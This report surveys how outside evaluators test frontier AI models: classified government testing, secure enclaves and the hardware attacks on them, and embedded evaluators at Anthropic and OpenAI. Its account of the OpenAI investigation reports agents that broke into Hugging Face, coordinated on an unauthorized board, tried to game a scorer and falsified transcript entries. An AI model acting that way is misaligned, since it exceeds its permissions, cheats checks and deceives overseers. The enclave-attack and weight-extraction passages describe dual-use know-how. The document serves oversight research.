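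The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has disclosed less about where it tests models. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. The announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, was published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. It does not state how many evaluations took place on classified systems, or whether CAISI ever held a copy of the weights.

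The public has since learned less about government testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. While the government was completing the order, officials told CAISI to remove the May announcement. After the president signed the order, they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework by its deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

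Under the order, when a model passes a classified threshold, participating developers give it to the government for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process can catch its errors. Classified testing can give officials knowledge of a model that does not come from the company's leadership, but if the results stay secret, the public has to trust the officials instead.

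The government is also building more places where such tests could happen. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for secret information about nuclear weapons. It will connect NNSA's laboratories, plants and other sites. NNSA did not mention model evaluations, but a shared system like this could let specialists at several sites test one installed copy of a model.

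### Private evaluators in air-gapped rooms

No private evaluator is publicly known to have tested a frontier model in an air-gapped room. The disclosed tests in classified environments involved government staff. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such test has happened, because a company or agency could keep one confidential.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, to assess the government's evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But government agencies fund them, so they would be better placed to check a developer's claims than to criticise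 those agencies.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible" for legal and geopolitical reasons. States may regard foreign evaluators as spies, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell still consider voluntary visits by foreign evaluators technically feasible, even with deeper access than evaluators usually get.

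These obstacles don't apply to an American nonprofit visiting an American developer. The nonprofit's staff might not need government clearances either, since the company can set its own admission rules for a room that holds only its own secrets. A developer with an isolated cluster could therefore invite a domestic evaluator without waiting for a treaty or a new agency, though it would have to reserve the chips and pay for the room.

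## Secure enclaves that let evaluators test from a distance

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read it. In an evaluation, the developer loads the model into the enclave and the evaluator loads the test. The test runs there, and only the results that both sides agreed to release leave the enclave. The evaluator can stay in their own office, and the developer never gives anyone a readable copy of the weights.

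The general technique is called confidential computing. Chip makers developed it for customers who rent cloud servers but don't want the cloud company to see their data. A white paper from Anthropic sets out design principles for serving an AI model with this technique to protect users' data, the model's weights and architecture, or both.

### An evaluation in an enclave, step by step

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. An evaluation can then proceed as follows:

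1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key. The evaluator does the same with its test questions.
2. One party starts an enclave, usually on a rented server. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it.
3. The chip signs the hashes. This signed statement is the attestation. It includes a random number supplied by the party that asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
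4. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. To learn what a hash stands for, someone has to build the software from its source code and get the same hash.
5. If everything matches, each party sends its key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. A program with one altered line would have a different hash and get no key.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the approved test. Nvidia's H100 chips have their own attestation and can encrypt their link to the main processor.
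7. A filter checks the results against agreed limits and releases them. The enclave shuts down, and its temporary memory key disappears.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, explains in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) why the keys have to arrive after the check. The enclave's program is not encrypted before it starts, so an attacker could read any secret stored in it.

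Step 4 works best if each side can read all the code, but the code that runs a model can reveal its architecture. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the developer hide parts of this code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays, and that none of these functions can send data out. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way.

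### Whom each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip maker. If its signing secrets leak, an attacker can forge attestations. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them from source. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target one victim.

They also assume that the cloud operator will not conspire with the chip maker. ANSSI is more worried about the operator acting alone. Chip makers say explicitly that their enclaves don't protect against physical attacks, and the operator has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, ANSSI also found that no cloud company let customers check every piece of start-up software in a confidential virtual machine, the type of enclave that can hold a whole operating system. It concluded that confidential computing isn't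 secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator.

The code reviewers matter just as much, because a chip will correctly attest to a program even if that program leaks data. If the reviewers miss a line that copies weights into the results, the weights will leave the enclave even if nobody breaks its encryption.

An attestation also describes the software as it loaded, and the software may change afterwards. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain highly capable models during hacking tests, because a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and halt the machine. ANSSI's account of the hardware makes this doubtful, since programs can add memory after start-up that the attestation does not cover. Evaluators would need separate monitoring to detect an agent tampering with a running test.

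### Pilots with stand-in and real models

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried an enclave evaluation in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side risked any secrets, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The participants agreed on the evaluation and ran it during a 28-minute call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

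The trial therefore mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes each side's ability to approve or refuse every computation as a success. But the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

In 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single H100 chip. AVERI used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. Google announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google could not see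 their prompts.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, is more cautious. Rewriting the model to use only open software would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders could not inspect all the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Because Google was the developer, the cloud operator and the verifier, AVERI had to trust it more than the design is meant to require.

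The weights were well protected because they never left Google's cloud. But the evaluators received only answers to prompts, as they would have over an API. The pilot showed that an enclave can hold a commercial model during a black-box test, but not how well enclaves would work for tests that need deeper access.

### A design for looking inside the model

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an enclave system for deep access, which it calls "de facto glass-box" access. This is similar to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described.

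The design adds two parts to the enclave. The first is an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of tools that give the evaluator analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. The second is an egress pipeline, which controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much of the model anyone could reconstruct from it. A similar white paper from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, suggests that such tools might record and steer activations, compute gradients for an input, and show which of a model's specialised sub-networks handled it.

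The ICML paper also describes three deployment layouts, which divide trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. Trust depends on who hosts the enclave, because the host has physical access to the machine. A developer hosting it in its own data centre could use a physical attack to expose the evaluator's questions or falsify the results, though it would learn nothing new about its own weights. If the enclave is at the evaluator's site, the weights are at risk instead. A third-party host protects the developer and evaluator from each other, but both must then trust another organisation.

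The paper calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready". The instrumentation layer is a concrete design that someone still has to build and test, and the paper suggests starting with a pilot facility of limited scope. ANSSI would probably dispute that confidential computing is ready for production. It agrees that the technology is commercially available and useful as an extra layer of defence, but it found no mature software that ties attestation to key delivery, and it thinks using enclaves safely still takes deep expertise.

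### From four gigabytes to four kilobytes

Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte activations per token. A full record of a 2,000-token transcript then takes up

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes × 2,000 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB).

Now suppose the evaluator has a linear probe for deception, which turns the activations at one layer into a single score for each token. If the probe runs inside the enclave and only the two-byte scores leave, the output is 2 × 2,000 = 4,000 bytes, or 4 kilobytes (KB), a million times less. The last column of this table shows how many transcripts an attacker would need to carry out 1 terabyte of weights if they could use every byte for that purpose.

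| What leaves the enclave | Size per transcript | Transcripts needed for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 4 GB | 250 |
| One probe score per token | 4 KB | 250 million |
| One average score per transcript | 2 bytes | 500 billion |

A genuine record of activations can also reveal weights, since an attacker can solve for them by treating the recorded values as simultaneous equations. In the simplest case, a layer has 10,000 incoming and 10,000 outgoing values. Each outgoing value depends on 10,000 unknown weights, and each token supplies one equation for them. If the tokens vary enough, the full records of five transcripts, which take up 20 GB, are enough to solve for all 100 million of the layer's weights. Real layers include other steps that make this harder, but a developer still has good reason not to release such records.

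Probe scores protect the weights much better, but a limit on bytes isn't enough. A 3,000-character description of the architecture fits into 4 KB, and a program could be written to hide it in the scores, so somebody has to review the program as well as measure its output. An evaluator could also run a different probe each time. With 10,000 independent probes at the same layer, the scores for one transcript add up to 40 megabytes, and the evaluator can work out every activation in that layer. The egress pipeline therefore has to keep a running total across requests and check what the answers reveal together.

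*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes addressing the hidden-message problem with a gateway that both parties trust. The gateway would capture the traffic leaving a group of AI computers so that the parties could verify it later. It would also remove from the data the small free choices in which a sender can hide a message. The paper is a design and feasibility study for verifying agreements on AI, but an evaluation could use the same kind of gateway.

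The reduction to 4 KB also removes most of what the evaluator might have found by accident. Suppose the deception probe gives high scores on 40 of the 2,000 tokens. The model may be deceiving the user, or the probe may be reacting to an odd style of writing, as happened in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues organised. An evaluator with the full record could compare those 40 tokens with others, notice something the scores don't show, such as a different layer representing the idea of being tested, and investigate it.

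The evaluator can recover some of this if the enclave keeps the 4 GB and runs follow-up programs on it. If agreeing on each program took as long as agreeing on the evaluation did in the 2024 pilot, ten follow-ups would take almost five hours, mostly in meetings. Even then, the evaluator would miss any pattern that nobody thought to look for before the enclave shut down and deleted the data.

The ICML paper's architecture largely resolves one part of the tension between deep access and security, because evaluators no longer need a copy of the weights to run deep tests on them. The paper states that the architecture "resolves" the tension, but the conflict returns when results leave the enclave, because more detailed results are more useful both to an evaluator who doesn't yet know what is wrong and to someone trying to copy the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research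 Priorities* (2026) fits the evidence better. It expects secure infrastructure to allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but acknowledges that some trade-offs remain and that few of the possible systems exist.

Enclaves work best for well-defined questions, such as whether a known type of probe detects sandbagging on a fixed set of tasks. A sealed room has an advantage for exploratory work because evaluators there can look through all 4 GB on a screen.

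### Attacks on enclave hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail (summarised by SC Media). The attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory chips and records the traffic. The memory is encrypted, but identical data stored at the same address always encrypts to the same value, and the researchers used such patterns to extract secret keys. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

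Some of the stolen keys were for signing attestations, and an attacker with one of these can make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave. The researchers showed that AI programs could run without protection on Nvidia chips whose attestation still looked valid. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged Intel attestation with nonsensical hashes that passed verification at the highest trust level. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, because both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection.

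For an evaluation, the worst case is that the developer sends its decryption key to a fake enclave and gives away the weights. To fake an enclave, an attacker needs physical access to a genuine server. If the developer accepts any genuine chip, the attacker might be able to use a key taken from a server bought elsewhere. Each attestation identifies the chip, so the developer can reduce this risk by accepting only particular chips and keeping those under guard. ANSSI similarly advises users who distrust their cloud provider to run on dedicated hardware in a controlled building. The evaluator can still work from home, because only the server needs guards.

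*PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that uses information leaked by a shared Nvidia chip while it is working. One customer could identify the architecture of a language model that another customer was running, and infer something about the prompt, even though the chip was partitioned between them. The attack did not target Nvidia's confidential computing mode, and a developer can avoid it by not sharing chips during an evaluation.

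*Kraken* (2026) presents attacks that use the electromagnetic signals a chip emits as it works. It includes a first demonstration that signals from a consumer graphics card running a language model can be detected beyond the card's immediate surroundings. Detecting these signals is far from stealing a frontier model from a data centre, and the card was not running an enclave. But encrypting the memory does not prevent such signals, because the chip has to decrypt data to compute with it. Shielding the room would help, as it does in facilities for classified work.

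These attacks matter less for a short test of a modest model than for months of work on a developer's best model. ANSSI observes that researchers have regularly defeated enclave protections in the ten years the technology has existed. A developer should therefore plan to update firmware quickly and withhold keys from any chip running an outdated version.

### Running cost and the largest models

Early enclaves suited language models poorly because they protected only the main processor. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reported that running benchmarks in such an enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. Graphics chips with built-in protection removed most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 5%.

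The public test closest to a deep evaluation at frontier scale comes from Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting and so has an interest in the result. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain used Tinfoil's service to study GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test was about feasibility and speed, and no developer had to fear theft. Pour Demain recorded activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK institute.

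Tinfoil reports that the enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. Normally, the main processor sends the graphics chip one instruction to replay a whole recorded sequence of operations. The recording tool can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of instructions for each token. In an enclave, traffic between the two chips is encrypted, and every exchange costs extra time. These are the timings from one set of runs:

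| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One instruction at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The percentages understate the total slowdown from recording activations in the enclave. Recording there took almost five times as long as running the model normally outside it, so a ten-hour test would take about 49 hours. Most of the delay comes from the recording tool, since recording without an enclave still took 3.5 times as long as a normal run. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a redesigned tool could use the slow mode only for the layers under study.

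Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that frontier models no longer fit in a single enclave. Developers would have to join many protected machines and encrypt the links between them. Trask and colleagues call this the next milestone. The 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal something about the model, even if nobody could read the messages.

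### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights, which is a number that ties the developer to those exact weights without disclosing them. It would then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator could check the proof with mathematics alone, without trusting a chip maker or a cloud operator, and a device like the one in TEE.fail could not forge it. The same method could in principle prove that a probe score is correct without releasing any activations.

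The obstacle is that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z. At a thousandfold slowdown, a 2,000-token transcript that normally takes 40 seconds to generate would take 11 hours, and 3,000 of them would take almost four years on the same hardware. Proofs for larger models also take more work, because they have to cover more arithmetic. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token performs about a trillion multiplications per token. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is also less practical than enclaves for running language models.

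Proofs could still be useful for spot checks. If an evaluator suspected that a developer had switched models during a test, the developer could prove that the committed weights produced five disputed answers in about 56 hours, at the same thousandfold slowdown. To show that customers get the same weights, the developer would also have to make its public service provide proofs or attestations.

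## Evaluators working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a long period, with access close to an employee's. An enclave only runs prewritten tests on a model, but many questions about risk concern the company, such as how its staff use unreleased models or what those models have done inside its network. Embedded evaluators can look for answers in the company's records and question the people who wrote them.

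### What a desk in the building adds

A developer keeps transcripts of its agents' work, records of training runs, incident reports and estimates of how fast its models are improving, none of which are in the models' weights. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and speak directly to employees. That lets them check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which no test of a finished model could establish.

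A developer can also send records to an evaluator elsewhere and arrange interviews by video. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report did not require evaluators to work on-site. Such reviews are limited because the evaluator mostly sees what the company thought to collect and send. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR could identify these faults remotely, but better data could only be collected inside Anthropic.

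Evaluators working on site can also get answers faster. If a written question takes three working days to answer and each answer raises the next question, ten questions take six weeks. An evaluator who can walk over to the right engineer might finish them in an afternoon. Someone with access to the company's internal search can find documents they would not have known to request.

According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR has tried shorter stays to stress-test companies' internal monitoring. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and one person from METR and one from Redwood Research were at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two at OpenAI had escorts, used company devices that never left the premises, and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

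### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

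The plan was for two days on the premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators raised questions about how the company had put together the data. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set of transcripts.

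The extra visits changed the investigators' understanding. Many messages between the agents contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had coordinated hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days as planned, they might have published an account that left out the most important organiser.

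The evaluators had two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. To read everything on the premises in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts and almost 4,000 messages and files a day.

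The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". They spent about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, which also raised their API rate limits. The agents reading the transcripts evidently ran on OpenAI's models, and those under investigation included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a blind spot shared by the company's models could have gone unnoticed. Using another developer's model would have reduced that risk, but doing so over its ordinary API would have sent OpenAI's raw transcripts to a competitor.

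Hugging Face could see from its own systems that somebody was attacking it. The investigators needed OpenAI's records to establish the following:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many had unintentionally received tasks that were impossible to complete, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.
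- They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.
- They joined in although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The investigators could see the belief in the chain of thought, but only OpenAI could tell them it was mistaken. About 7% of the raw transcripts examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators saw only small-scale falsification.

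OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 excerpts from the raw chain of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the size of the data. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

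The investigation's narrow scope is harder to defend than the redactions. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how the company had investigated the attack and planned to respond. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but almost no independent information about how the company acted. OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May, yet the investigators had no mandate to examine the obvious question of whether managers had ignored warnings. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

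METR also admitted to a conflict of interest, because its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These considerations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their substantive claims. According to NDTV, experts have raised a related objection that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out such reviews. In this case OpenAI chose the investigators and the questions, but it shared data generously once they were inside and twice extended their visit.

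### The METR team at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, is meant to last, whereas the investigators at OpenAI left after studying one incident. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

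The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when a question requires them. The embedded METR team is also separated from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but it also means fewer people could spot a mistake.

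Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic hopes that evaluators with deep access will understand its systems about as well as it does, and will then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. To do this, evaluators need expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

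How much of that access and freedom an evaluator gets depends on its tier:

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | Its findings, without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Third | Nearly everything an employee on the risk teams can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

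METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of the chemical and biological material in Anthropic's previous risk report before starting on the August one, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting with a narrow review is sensible, especially in a field where details can be dangerous. But readers of a favourable review from the first tier can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

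On 18 September, Anthropic announced a much larger partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic presented the partnership as a step towards embedding evaluators, but in October it said its arrangements with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

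Accenture could supply far more people than METR, but its independence is doubtful. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but says that neither exists yet. Its own standard is that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Accenture does not clearly meet that standard, because it relies on Claude for its business and Anthropic is paying it to test Claude.

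### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators but had not presented a plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In November, OpenAI promised four outside groups "deep access", which leaves open which records they can read and whether the company can stop them from publishing. Anthropic's tiers differ on these two points. OpenAI had already dealt with both questions when the Hugging Face investigators read raw transcripts on its premises under broad redaction rights.

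Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made a more general pledge in September, when they, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet this commitment with an annual review of documents, so the accord does not guarantee evaluators on-site access. Anthropic is also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

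### What METR found in Anthropic's records

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 did not determine how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, but a separate METR team was already examining the company's records. From 12 August to 29 October, the team had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

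NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this project began well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The project is still good evidence of what evaluators can learn with similar access, although it did not result from the October arrangement.

Anthropic gave the team measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and headcount, and its forecasts for future models. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these models finished training between July and October. Someone with only the public models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

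METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It estimated that since October 2025 the score had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

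METR could not determine from benchmarks alone how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for a majority, perhaps 80%. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level if the overall rate has doubled, or 2.6 times if it has tripled.

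To judge how close it is to a danger threshold, Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the pace. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

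In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

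The gap between the public and private reports is the clearest case so far of deep access correcting the impression a company gave the public. But Anthropic could have sent the private report to METR's office, so the discovery depended more on the company's willingness to share than on the evaluators being on site. The interviews and internal data are stronger evidence for working on site, because the researchers could ask what the figures meant. Some of the interview evidence was weak, though. Staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR's estimate of overall progress is far lower, and METR had warned in May that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

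Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that outsiders would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

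That is a serious reason, since the risk METR was measuring would grow if every developer sped up. It also means that deep access has let only a few more people know the evidence. METR, as well as Anthropic's leadership, can now say how fast the company's research is moving, but if they disagree, the public still cannot tell which is right.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so the examiners work on-site to spot dangers to the public in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

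Bank examiners read internal records, question staff and learn how the institution works over months, much as METR's team does, but their legal position is very different. American law entitles federal examiners to inspect a bank's records, makes it a crime to obstruct them corruptly, and gives their agencies the power to order changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, pays its examiners from fees it charges all those banks. A bank therefore can't choose a friendlier examiner or save money by dismissing a strict one.

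METR has none of these protections. It works at Anthropic by agreement, sees only what the agreement allows, and can't order the company to do anything. Donations pay its staff, so Anthropic can't pressure it by withholding fees, but Anthropic could decline to renew the agreement. Faculty's position is even less like an examiner's, because the company it evaluates pays for its work.

Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR publishes under its own name and can object publicly to redactions. This makes up for some of the powers it lacks, because a company about to sell shares or facing new laws has reason to fear a critical report. But publicity works only while people are paying attention, and only if enough evidence is left after redaction for readers to take the criticism seriously.

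Legal powers can also go unused. In August 2026, two US banking regulators restricted their own use of warnings and enforcement so that examiners would focus on material financial risks instead of problems with process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. In October, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to reverse the change, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A similar rule would work badly for AI evaluators. Much of METR's most useful criticism of Anthropic, such as its complaint about the staff survey, has concerned process and documentation, because nobody can yet measure the underlying risk the way a bank measures its losses.

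Bank regulators have also had decades to settle what examiners should look at. Anthropic says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the bank comparison works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Evaluators with employee-like access have as much to read as an employee does. A small team that is also designing its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up with that reading, and will miss things in the areas it doesn't get to.

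The November assessment took two and a half staff eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer one difficult question with a wide margin of uncertainty. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten such studies if they do nothing else. That could cover the main chapters of a risk report, but not every training run, release and incident at a company whose research is accelerating.

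Krell accepts that auditors with limited time make real findings in the areas they reach, but he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". That criticism is weaker if evaluators pick records at random from the whole company, because a random sample is also evidence about the records nobody read. If they read 300 random records and find no instance of a problem, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1% of the records. With 3,000 records, the limit falls to about 0.1%. These limits hardly depend on how many records the company has, so a small team can check whether a safety rule is generally followed even in a very large laboratory.

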